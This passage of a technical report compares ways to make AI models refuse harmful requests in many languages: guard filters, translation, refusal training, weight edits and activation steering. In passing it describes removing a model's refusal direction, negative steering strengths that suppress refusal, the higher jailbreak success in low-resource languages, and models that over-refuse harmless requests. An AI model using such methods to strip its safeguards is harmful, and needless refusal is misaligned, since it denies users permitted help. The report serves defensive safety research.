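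Llama Guard 3 mostly errs by missing harmful content. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that on PolyGuard's test requests, 96% of Llama Guard 3's flags were correct, but it caught only 58% of the harmful requests. On RTP-LX, a collection of toxic text in many languages, it caught 29%. A deployer who checked only flagged requests would see very few mistakes.

Lenin and colleagues publish both error rates for the multilingual HaloGuard, which they released in November 2026:

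| Language of the answer | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Ten other European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% |

These rates are probably optimistic, since the developers used the guard's failures on this same test to create training examples. The weakness in Hindi probably doesn't come from bad translation, because PolyGuard's reviewers gave Hindi the highest translation score of the 16 languages they checked. The Qwen Team reports results for Hindi and Thai only within an average over eight languages, so a similar weakness in Qwen3Guard would be hard to see.

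*PL-Guard* (2025), which tests safety in Polish, warns that machine-translated training data may miss the nuances of a language. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore trained on local categories of harm and on Singlish, the local mix of English and other languages. LionGuard 2 did better than commercial moderation services, and its developers found that adding naively translated data made it worse. But when Kumar and colleagues removed poor translations from their data, one version of PolyGuard improved and another got worse. These results therefore support using local data more clearly than they support cleaning up translated data.

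### Hosted moderation services

A deployer can also send text to a moderation service that a large developer runs. This saves it from operating a guard model, but it cannot retrain the service or keep an old version running. Kumar and colleagues compared three services with PolyGuard in 2025. The table gives F1 scores on the requests from MultiJail and XSafety:

| Filter | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, multilingual | XSafety, English | XSafety, multilingual |
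|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 82.6 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 22.5 |
| Google's text moderation | 83.1 | 80.9 | 50.4 | 41.8 |
| Perspective API | 53.8 | 45.4 | 27.6 | 6.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 93.9 | 86.4 | 72.1 | 35.3 |

OpenAI's and Google's services had almost the same score on MultiJail in English, but Google's score fell far less in other languages. Perspective API detects only toxic language, so it is a poor choice for catching a politely worded request for a weapon. The labels for which requests were harmful came from GPT-4o, and the providers may have changed their services since the test. A deployer can use the table to choose which services to test, but should test them before buying one.

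Results for single languages vary even more. OpenAI's service caught 99.8% of a set of toxic Portuguese texts, but only 41.6% of a Ukrainian set and 34% of a set of toxic Thai tweets. Google's service caught 97.6%, 86.6% and 41.8% of the same sets. Llama Guard 3 caught 11.5% of the Thai tweets, although Thai is one of its eight supported languages. The texts differ between languages, so part of the gap between languages may come from harder Thai examples. These tests also don't measure false alarms.

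### Translation before an English filter

The shop can translate each message into English and run an English filter on the translation instead of buying a multilingual filter. The closed model still reads the original message.

Lemofouet and colleagues review a 2025 study by Bell and colleagues that compared the two approaches on toxic text. Translating first worked better in most of the low-resource languages. However, the review does not give separate rates for missed harm and false alarms. A method that detects insults may also be worse at detecting instructions for making a poison.

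HaloGuard's error rates offer a way to estimate how good the translation has to be, because its test has the same conversations in every language. The English rates are roughly what a perfect translation would achieve. Suppose that translation disguises a share d of the harmful answers so badly that the filter misses all of them. The miss rate is then

(1 − d) × 4.6% + d × 100%

Without translation, the filter misses 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi, so translation lowers the miss rate as long as d is under about 18%. In Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the filter misses only 7.5%, so d has to be under 3%. False alarms need the same check. In Hindi, translation would reduce them only if it made fewer than about 8.5% of harmless answers look harmful.

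Translation is therefore most promising where the multilingual filter is weak and the translation is reasonably good. Hausa and Somali may not meet both conditions, since both tools learn from text and these languages have less of it. The deployer can find out which approach works better by running both on the same harmful and harmless messages and having native speakers read the ones where the verdicts differ.

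### A threshold for each language

The same classifier score can mean different things in different languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested an open-weight toxicity classifier on harmless sentences written to resemble hate speech. The typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5, a typical sentence of this kind would pass in French but be wrongly flagged in Portuguese.

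The same problem affects Qwen3Guard's two settings. On toxic requests, switching the 8B model from strict to loose lowered its F1 from 92 to 75 in English, from 88 to 44 in Arabic, and from 84 to 44 on average across the 30 languages the report groups together. A deployer who tested the loose setting only in English would greatly underestimate its effect in other languages.

Lowering the threshold for every low-resource language would not work either, because some guards miss more attacks in these languages while others block more harmless actions. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that approve or block an AI agent's actions, such as sending a payment. They translated only the user's request. In Amharic, Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks than in English, while the larger Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked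 5.0 points more harmless actions. A lower threshold might help the smaller model but would make the larger one block even more harmless actions. The strongest commercial models' results barely changed across the languages tested, so using one as the guard may be worth the cost.

To set a threshold, the deployer can collect harmless messages in each language, decide what false-alarm rate it can accept, and choose the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within that rate. It then measures recall on harmful requests. The samples have to be large. If a filter flags 10 of 1,000 harmless messages, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. In the example of a million requests, that range is about 5,000 to 18,000 false alarms.

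Small samples can also make a filter's accuracy appear to differ between languages when it does not. If a filter has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and the test has 100 cases per language, the best and worst results will differ by about 9 points on average by chance. Messages that mix languages need their own sample, since PolyGuard's F1 fell from 94 on English requests to 89 when the requests switched between languages.

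### Do filters respond to harm or to wording?

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* argues that filters both miss harm and raise false alarms because they learn which words and phrases tend to appear in harmful text, not what the writer is trying to do. On this view, they flag people who quote an insult to object to it, or who use a slur for their own group as a sign of belonging. They also miss harm in polite words, such as an adult asking a child to keep their chats secret. Speakers of poorly served languages could suffer from both errors.

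The paper tests this in eleven languages, using sentences that look hateful but aren't and sentences that are hateful without slurs or insults. PolyGuard flagged 57% to 69% of the harmless sentences. Qwen3Guard 8B flagged only 20% to 31%, but it missed 63% of the hateful sentences in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, compared with 9% in English.

In the paper's romanised Hindi tests, both guards scored a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one only 54% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so no threshold could fix the results. Qwen3Guard also raised its fewest false alarms in romanised Hindi, so reporting only false alarms would have made romanised Hindi look like the best-served language.

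The guards were built to judge requests to a language model and its answers, so these tests fall outside their intended use, as the paper acknowledges. The tests' harmless sentences are also deliberately difficult, so ordinary customers would trigger far fewer false alarms. Results in Arabic show how much the task matters. HaloGuard's error rates on harmful answers are close in Arabic and English, while all three guard models in the hate-speech test did badly in Arabic. HaloGuard wasn't in that test, so some of the difference may come from the guard rather than the task.

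Developers can also train guards not to rely on particular words. The Qwen Team paired requests such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" so the guard would not treat "make" as a warning sign. HaloGuard's developers added innocent uses of words such as "coke" and "shoot". Both methods address the criticism directly, but HaloGuard's specially written pairs are in English, and Qwen3Guard still made the errors above after this training.

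Demirkiran and Ernstberger's results suggest that wording is only part of the problem. They also reworded the requests in English, and every guard that changed its verdicts did so less often than when they translated the requests. A guard can therefore handle unfamiliar phrasing in English and still fail in Amharic because it processes the language poorly. Training it to look for behaviour would not remove that weakness.

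The paper proposes a filter that recognises what a message does but doesn't test one, so the proposal has less evidence behind it than the criticism. Its authors also have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops such systems. For measuring any filter, the paper usefully recommends that native speakers write the look-alike pairs of harmful and harmless messages, in the script customers actually use.

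## Training a model to refuse in many languages

Refusal training changes a model's weights so that the model itself declines harmful requests. A filter leaves the weights unchanged, so a model that gives harmful help in Amharic will still do so whenever the filter misses a request. Only the developer of a closed-weight model can fully train it to refuse.

### Learning from examples

Supervised refusal training shows the model harmful requests together with the refusals it should write. If x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the refusal, the loss is

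loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how unlikely the model considered the next token of the refusal. Training repeats these steps over thousands of examples:

1. The software runs the request and the refusal through the model and records the probability of each token in the refusal.
2. It adds up the loss.
3. It works backwards through the layers to find out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss.
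4. It moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

If the model gives the first word of a Swahili refusal a probability of 2%, that word adds 3.9 to the loss. Training that raises the probability to 80% reduces this to 0.2.

The third step uses the weights and activations of every layer, and the fourth overwrites the weights. A text-only interface allows neither step. Training on refusals alone can teach a model to refuse too much, so developers usually mix in harmless requests paired with helpful answers.

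*English as Defense Proxy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train models to refuse in many languages without translating thousands of harmful requests. Each training example keeps the request in English, adds an instruction such as "Please answer in Swahili", and pairs it with a standard refusal in Swahili. The trained models resisted over 99% of the MultiJail requests, including those in other languages, and kept 95% of their average performance on ordinary tasks.

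The idea came from an experiment with Llama 3 8B. When the request and the answer were both in a low-resource language, the model gave harmful help with 18.8% of requests. The rate fell to 13.0% when only the request was in English, and to 2.9% when only the answer was in English. A small DeepSeek model showed the same pattern. The language of the answer therefore seems to matter more than the language of the request. A deployer could try to use this without any training by having a closed model answer in English and translating the result, but would have to test whether it works on a current model.

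### Learning from preferences

Preference training gives the model two answers to the same request and teaches it to favour one of them. Most of the studies below use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x))])

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The model in training assigns each answer a probability p, and a frozen copy from before training assigns it p₀. As in the Stanford study's formula, σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how much a given change from p₀ to p counts.

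Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built a set of such pairs, called RefusEU, in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. In one pair, a Slovenian user asks how to fill out a false insurance claim. The chosen answer begins "Žal moram zavrniti vašo prošnjo" ("Unfortunately I must reject your request"). The rejected answer, also in Slovenian, begins by explaining that there are several ways to do it.

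Before training, p and p₀ are equal, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the refusal by 8 and lowers that of the harmful answer by 12, the bracket becomes 20, and with RefusEU's β of 0.1 the loss falls to 0.13. The loss would be the same if both answers had become less likely, as long as the harmful answer's log-probability had fallen by 20 more than the refusal's. DPO therefore makes the refusal more likely relative to that particular harmful answer, but doesn't guarantee that the model will write the refusal.

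Like supervised training, DPO requires changing the model's weights. It also takes considerable hardware. Krasnodębska and colleagues used 12 data-centre graphics processors to train an 8-billion-parameter model and 24 to train a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Which languages to train on

RefusEU covers 12 European languages. Language models wrote the requests in each language. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote the refusals, and a copy modified not to refuse wrote the harmful answers. Two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, screened the results, which left 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test requests per language.

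A researcher checked 100 pairs per language in English translation. All 1,200 refusals were valid, but the rejected answer was dangerous in only 57 of the German pairs, compared with 96 of the Polish. Many German pairs therefore taught the model to prefer a refusal over a harmless answer.

Krasnodębska and colleagues studied how refusals spread between languages, starting with Llama models whose refusals other people had removed by deleting the refusal direction. This direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The table gives unsafe-response rates before and after training. The "larger" languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the "smaller" ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

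| Training data | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages | 8B answers in the language of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 99.8% |
| None (refusals removed) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% | 91.4% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% | 68.8% |
| The six larger languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% | 81.8% |
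| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 70.6% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 68.4% |

For the 70B model, training on all 12 languages worked best. In Slovenian, 1.5% of the model's responses were then unsafe, compared with 19.8% after training on English alone. The researchers describe training on all 12 languages as the best choice for both models, but in their figures it was the worst of the four options overall for the 8B model.

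Training on all 12 languages used 12 times as many pairs as training on English alone, so some of the 70B model's improvement could come from more training rather than from more languages. A fairer test would use the same number of pairs each time.

The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. Training on Latvian left an unsafe-response rate of 8.1% in Latvian and 35% in English. Training on English left rates of 6.2% in Latvian and 0.9% in English. For this model, English pairs reduced unsafe responses more than Latvian pairs did, even in Latvian. The model may have been relearning refusals that it had first learned mostly in English, so a model that had never learned to refuse could respond differently to the same training.

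### What refusal training cost in RefusEU

A model with a low unsafe-response rate can still refuse in a language the user can't read. Before retraining, the 8B model answered 74% of Slovak requests in Slovak. After training on English pairs, it did so for 23%. Training on all 12 languages didn't solve this, even though each refusal in the training data was in the language of its request. The share of French requests answered in French fell from 98% to 22%. The 70B model almost always answered in the language of the request, but after training on all 12 languages, it answered 14% of Italian requests in another language.

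OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers tested without retraining, gave harmful help with no more than 2% of requests in any language. But it answered fewer than 1% of the German requests in German, because it nearly always refused with the same English sentence.

General knowledge barely changed. Average scores on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many languages, fell by about 0.3 points at most. But a multiple-choice exam can miss damage to a model's writing. The researchers also asked for short everyday texts, such as polite requests, which another model graded from 1 to 5. In the smaller languages, the 70B model's score for doing the task correctly fell from 4.15 to 3.31 after training on all 12 languages.

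Some of that drop could come from over-refusal, which the study did not measure because RefusEU contains only harmful requests. The judges are another weakness because the two guards that screened the training data also graded the answers, and Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support any of the six smaller languages. GPT-4o mini decided when the guards disagreed.

### Pulling translations together

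*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train refusals in a language such as Kurdish using only translated requests, whereas preference pairs in Kurdish would also require good and bad answers in Kurdish. The model learns to refuse from ordinary English preference pairs, while a second loss trains it to process each translated request in the same way as the English original.

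The second loss, the multilingual consistency loss, works as follows:

1. A translation system puts each training request into the other languages.
2. The model reads each version, and the software takes the activation at the last token of the request, normally from the final layer.
3. A small matrix, which the software trains along with the model, converts each activation into a new vector. The software scales every vector to length 1.
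4. The software puts the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix and calculates its singular values, s₁, s₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. They measure how far the vectors spread along each of several perpendicular directions.

If all the vectors lie along one line, s₁ is as large as it can be and the others are zero. The loss rewards the model for getting closer to that state:

consistency loss = −log[exp(s₁ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)]

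total loss = refusal-training loss + λ × consistency loss

τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between the singular values, and λ controls the weight given to consistency. With two languages, the singular values depend only on the cosine similarity c of the two vectors. When c is positive, they are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). If training raises c from 0.2 to 0.9, the singular values change from 1.10 and 0.89 to 1.38 and 0.32, and the loss with τ = 1 falls from 0.60 to 0.30.

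The only extra data is translated requests, which raised the training text from 0.59 million tokens to about 1.8 million in the experiments. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how strongly the model prefers safe answers in English and trains it to prefer them just as strongly in other languages. Bu and colleagues estimate that this method takes about 15 million tokens.

Bu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B in ten languages. The table gives the share of its answers that counted as safe in seven of them:

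| Language | Original model | After DPO in English | After DPO with the consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Chinese | 96.1% | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 95.0% |
| Urdu | 33.9% | 50.6% | 92.8% |
| Pashto | 21.1% | 30.0% | 91.1% |
| Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 97.2% |
| Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% |

The low starting figures probably exaggerate how much harmful help the original model gave. After training with MPO, 4.4% of the Swahili answers on this test counted as safe, yet the same model gave harmful help with 0.3% of the Swahili requests on MultiJail. The two tests use different requests, but a gap that large suggests that many Swahili answers were neither safe refusals nor harmful help.

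Training with the consistency loss also reduced harmful answers on MultiJail. The share of Swahili requests that the model gave harmful help with fell from 30.8% to 0.6%. In five languages not used in training, including Thai and Javanese, the average fell from 8.1% to 0.5%. DPO in English alone lowered that average to 3.6%.

The effect on general knowledge depended on the model. On a multilingual exam, Qwen's score fell from 55.2 to 52.7, while that of Google's Gemma 2 9B rose from 49.3 to 54.6. Applying the loss to a middle or late layer of Qwen instead of the last one preserved more of its multilingual knowledge but improved safety less. Bu and colleagues think the last layer handles more language-specific information, so making the languages' representations more similar there does more damage. Their main experiments don't measure over-refusal, although the training could also make the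 representation of a harmless Kurdish question more similar to those of requests the model has learned to refuse.

### Training from templates

Language models often refuse to translate the harmful requests a developer needs for training. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoid this by removing the harmful words first. "How do I make an explosive at home?" becomes "How do I make (substance) at home?", which a model will translate. Once the template is in Hindi, for example, software can fill the gap with a dangerous substance or a harmless one, such as soap.

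Their process, published in October 2026, has these stages:

1. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, replaces the harmful words in an English request with labelled gaps.
2. A second model checks that the template still makes sense.
3. Gemma translates the template, and the second model checks the translation and the position of the gaps. Each template also gets two paraphrases.
4. Gemma fills the gaps with harmful terms, harmless terms, or local names from a "cultural card", a list of groups, events and institutions for each language.
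5. The second model checks the finished requests.

The training part of the resulting collection, MSafeTemp, starts from 2,000 English requests and covers 44 languages. The harmless versions address the main weakness of RefusEU by pairing nearly identical sentences, one with a refusal and the other with a helpful answer. The local names add harms that translation misses. In otherwise identical requests, local and generic terms caused failures about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that failed with either term failed with both.

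Training has two rounds. The first is supervised, and its training mix is 10.5% refusals of harmful requests, 16% answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and 73.5% general instructions. For the second round, the researchers sample answers from the newly trained model and use them as preference pairs for DPO. Because the model rarely helps with harmful requests by then, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs concern harmless requests, so this round mostly teaches it to stop refusing them. A small supervised term keeps the chosen answers likely.

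The figures below show each model before training, after the first round and after the second. The safety test covers 59 languages besides English.

| Model | Unsafe-response rate | Over-refusal rate | Score on a maths test in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
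| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |

The second round reversed most of the increase in Llama's refusals of harmless requests. Apertus ended up refusing fewer harmless requests than before the first round, but Olmo still refused about seven times as many. All three models got worse at maths, and the researchers suspect that the general instructions in the training mix and the strength of the supervised training were to blame. A developer would probably use its own, better mix, so the loss may be avoidable.

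Averages hide some large differences between languages. The table gives unsafe-response rates before and after both rounds:

| Language | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 4.8% → 1.1% | 7.2% → 1.7% | 8.5% → 1.5% |
| Hindi | 6.6% → 1.3% | 20.7% → 1.8% | 25.0% → 8.2% |
| Bengali | 8.6% → 1.5% | 30.8% → 2.4% | 27.5% → 4.5% |
| Swahili | 13.9% → 1.4% | 16.8% → 2.6% | 20.3% → 1.0% |
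| Amharic | 31.8% → 1.3% | 15.3% → 3.6% | 5.8% → 23.1% |
| Hausa (not in training) | 11.1% → 6.9% | 8.7% → 3.6% | 19.4% → 6.0% |
| Nepali (not in training) | 6.3% → 1.9% | 30.9% → 3.5% | 23.1% → 7.5% |

Olmo became four times as unsafe in Amharic, even though the training data included Amharic. This may be because Olmo could barely write Amharic before and learned to give answers in it, including to requests it should have refused.

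The benefits of training mostly carried over to the 16 languages not used in it. Llama's rate of unsafe responses fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the trained languages and to 2.1% in the others. Safety improved less in Hausa than in most languages, so a developer with many Hausa-speaking users should still include Hausa in the training.

The harmless examples need closer checking. In one study, native or fluent speakers of 11 languages agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. The true over-refusal rates may therefore be lower than those in the table, since some of the refusals were probably right. Training may also have rewarded the models for answering some requests they should have declined.

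Neuwinger and colleagues also tested public models from the earlier studies on MultiJail. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on RefusEU gave essentially no harmful help in any language group, including one with Swahili and Javanese, which RefusEU doesn't cover. Outside English, the model without this training gave harmful help in 3.3% of cases on average, and one trained with MPO did so in 3.9%. The RefusEU result is impressive, but without an over-refusal rate, we can't tell whether the model recognises harm in Javanese or also refuses harmless requests.

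### Changing selected parts of a model

Ordinary refusal training can alter every weight, including those the model uses for maths or for writing Slovak. Several groups have tried to limit the damage by changing only the parts that matter most for refusals.

*Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) adjusts only the attention heads most responsible for harmful answers in each language. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from other positions in the text. The paper reports fewer harmful answers from Llama, Qwen and Mistral models in high-, medium- and low-resource languages, without a loss in overall performance.

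Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, look for chains of connected neurons, which they call safety pathways. A neuron here is one number in the part of a layer that processes each position separately. They keep the neurons that contribute strongly to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then link two neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tend to be active together or if altering the first changes the second. Some of the links found in English also appear in other languages. When they disabled these shared links in Qwen3 8B, the rate of unsafe responses on MultiJail in languages other than English rose from 44% to 79%. Disabling the same number of random links changed almost nothing.

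The method trains a model on harmful requests and their refusals, translated from English, and updates only the weights attached to the English pathways. These make up 0.46% of the weights in Gemma 2 9B, 0.59% in Qwen3 8B and 0.71% in Llama 3.1 8B. On MultiJail, Llama's unsafe-response rate fell from 37.8% to 5.7% in Swahili, from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali and from 52.4% to 2.0% in Korean.

A comparison with other ways of training shows how much the choice of weights mattered. The figures are average unsafe-response rates on MultiJail:

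| Weights updated | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pathways | 2.5% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Random pathways of the same size | 9.6% | 26.9% | 9.0% |
| All weights | 8.7% | 24.5% | 8.9% |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 2.5% | 24.9% | 5.9% |

Random pathways achieved most of the improvement for Llama, from a starting rate of 31.9%. LoRA, a common and much simpler method that trains small matrices added to the model, did just as well for Gemma. Choosing the right weights made a large difference only for Qwen, and Qwen's figures are less certain because the paper lists its starting rate as 15% in one table and 28% in another.

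Scores on multilingual maths and knowledge tests changed by about half a point at most for Llama and rose slightly for Qwen. On XSTest, a set of harmless English requests that sound harmful, over-refusal fell from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen.

Adding translated examples to the English requests and refusals used in training still lowered Qwen's average rate on MultiJail from 23.4% to 8.3%. Leaving out a single language had a smaller effect. Training without any Nepali examples cut Gemma's rate in Nepali from 13.7% to 2.9%, though training without Bengali examples cut its rate in Bengali only from 13.0% to 7.3%.

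Sarvam-30B, an open-weight model for English and major Indian languages, sends each token through 6 of 128 small networks, called experts, in most of its layers. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that in the last layer the experts push the model towards refusing, while the attention block pushes against it. They then tried to strengthen refusals without training, by scaling parts of the model up or down as it ran. They measured the side effects using perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

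| Change in the last layer | Harmful requests newly refused | Perplexity compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the attention block's output | 54% | 1.09 times |
| Quarter the attention block's output | 37% | 1.92 times |
| Double the experts' output | 50%, but with garbled answers | 2.16 times |
| Triple the output of the expert that every token uses | 0% | 23.7 times |

The percentages count only requests that the model had previously helped with. Halving the attention output was clearly the best option, and the model then refused only 1 of 35 harmless requests. Strengthening the experts mostly broke the model, and the 50% result comes from only six requests. Changing a few individual attention heads had no effect. Perplexity was measured on English Wikipedia text, so the model's performance could have degraded more in Tamil or Punjabi.

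Someone who holds the weights could make the best of these changes permanent by halving the values in the matrix that produces the attention block's output. But the right change depends on the model. In Qwen3-30B, a second mixture-of-experts model, weakening attention also barely raised perplexity, but the component that suppressed refusals was in a different layer. A developer would have to repeat the search for each new model, and both the search and the change require access to the internals.

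### Fine-tuning through a provider's interface

Customer fine-tuning falls between training a model and using one, because the customer supplies the examples while the provider chooses the training method and decides which examples to accept. It is also getting harder to buy. OpenAI is winding down its service and Anthropic doesn't offer one on the Claude interface, though Amazon still sells one for some of its own models.

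It is uncertain whether such a service can improve refusals in a neglected language. Supervised training of open-weight models on translated requests and refusals greatly reduced harmful answers in Swahili and Bengali, which is encouraging. But those models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and often failed in these languages before this training. A stronger closed model may have less room to improve, and none of the experiments above used a provider's service.

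The customer also has fewer methods available. The consistency loss needs activations, and the selective edits need activations and control over individual weights. Supervised examples are the most practical option, and DPO is possible only where the provider offers it. A provider that screens training files could reject a set of harmful requests, even if every answer is a refusal. It would be more likely to reject preference pairs because they also contain harmful answers. The customer should ask about both before paying for translations.

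A shop that wants better refusals in Hausa could copy the proportions that Neuwinger and colleagues used. Out of 1,000 examples, about 105 would be harmful requests with refusals in Hausa, 160 would be harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers, and 735 would be ordinary customer questions. Native speakers should write or check the refusals, since the model will also learn any mistakes in them. A set this small may have little effect, and the shop should compare the result with that of a better system prompt.

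Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even when the data is harmless, such as past customer questions. To check for this, the customer should run the same refusal test before and after fine-tuning, including in languages that were not in the training file. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite work by Poppi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmful English examples also made models less safe in other languages.

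## Steering a model's activations towards refusal

Activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, can make the model refuse more often without retraining. The method is attractive for languages such as Hausa and Yoruba because the vector can be computed from English requests alone, so nobody has to write thousands of refusals in each language. In several open-weight models, steering has greatly increased refusals of harmful requests in these languages. Its main drawback is that the model often refuses harmless requests too.

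### Calculating and adding the refusal direction

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect harmful requests and harmless ones. Recent studies used between 32 and 200 of each kind per language.
2. Run the model on every request and record its activation at one layer, usually at the last token before the answer begins.
3. Average the activations for the harmful requests, do the same for the harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the refusal direction.
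4. Repeat this for several layers, and try each direction at several strengths on requests held back from the first step.
5. When a customer's message arrives, add the best direction at its layer, at every token position.

If h(x) is the activation for request x, the direction r and its version of length 1, r̂, are

r = average of h(x) over harmful requests − average of h(x) over harmless requests

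r̂ = r / |r|

and steering with strength α replaces each activation h with

h′ = h + α × r̂

Each request's score on the direction is h · r̂, found by multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding the results. Because r̂ has length 1, steering adds α to every request's score.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the harmful average is (5, 1) and the harmless average is (2, −3), then r is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A request with the activation (1, 2) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Steering with a strength of 3 moves its activation to (2.8, 4.4), which scores 5.2.

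The right layer and steering strength differ from model to model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) chose the smallest strength that made a model refuse at least 90% of harmful requests while keeping over-refusal below a set limit. This was a strength of 100 at layer 20 for Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 at layer 16 for Llama 3 8B. A developer therefore cannot copy settings from one model to another, and has to repeat the search for each new version.

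An ordinary interface does not allow steering, because calculating the averages requires reading activations, and adding the vector requires changing them between two layers. The main controls that customers of closed models get are system prompts, which act before the first layer, and sampling settings, which act after the last.

A provider could sell steering without releasing its weights by keeping the vector on its own machines and letting customers choose the strength, α. It would have to exclude negative values, which push the model away from refusing. A deployer that wants steering should plan to use an open-weight model unless its provider confirms that it offers steering. The hardware is affordable for small models. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) steered models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card,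 though a 70-billion-parameter model needed two data-centre processors.

### A direction shared between languages

English can supply the vector only if refusals in other languages depend on the same direction. Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse to find out. They took harmful and harmless English requests from existing collections and put them into 13 other languages with Google Translate. The test part has 572 harmful requests per language. A guard model called WildGuard graded English translations of the answers, and the table gives the share of harmful requests that three models helped with:

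| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

When the researchers removed the English direction from the models' activations, the models also helped with many more harmful requests in the other languages, which suggests that refusals rely on something the languages share. The directions calculated separately in each language were also nearly parallel. In Llama, they were most similar around layer 12.

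Wang and colleagues attribute the models' frequent help with harmful requests in Yoruba to the activations for harmful and harmless requests lying closer together outside English. Gemma's silhouette scores, which measure this separation, fit the explanation, falling from 0.31 in English to 0.23 in Yoruba, the lowest of the five languages they report. But Llama and Qwen both separate the two kinds of request better in Yoruba than in German, so poor separation cannot be the whole explanation.

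One of the study's experiments is encouraging, although the study did not test a defence. The researchers calculated the average difference in a model's activations between harmful requests it had failed to refuse and those it had refused. Subtracting this difference from the activations made the model refuse nearly all the requests it had missed. The experiment does not show how many harmless requests the model would also have refused.

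### Why steering can block harmless requests

Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 4 on the refusal direction. In English, harmful requests score 6 and harmless ones 1, so the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. In Yoruba, harmful requests score 2 and harmless ones 1.5, so it answers both. Steering the activations by 3 along this direction raises the Yoruba scores to 5 and 4.5, so the model refuses both.

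A strength of 2.3 would raise the average scores to 4.3 for harmful requests and 3.8 for harmless ones, on either side of the threshold. This would separate the two kinds only if every request scored very close to its average. Real requests vary, so with a gap of just 0.5, many harmful requests would fall below the threshold and many harmless ones would rise above it.

Steering would work much better if harmless Yoruba requests scored −1 instead of 1.5. Adding 3 would then raise harmful requests to 5 and harmless ones to 2, and the model would refuse only the harmful ones. In this hypothetical case, the model would tell the two kinds apart quite well in Yoruba, but all the scores would be too low. Adding the same amount to every score can correct that, but it cannot widen the gap between harmful and harmless requests.

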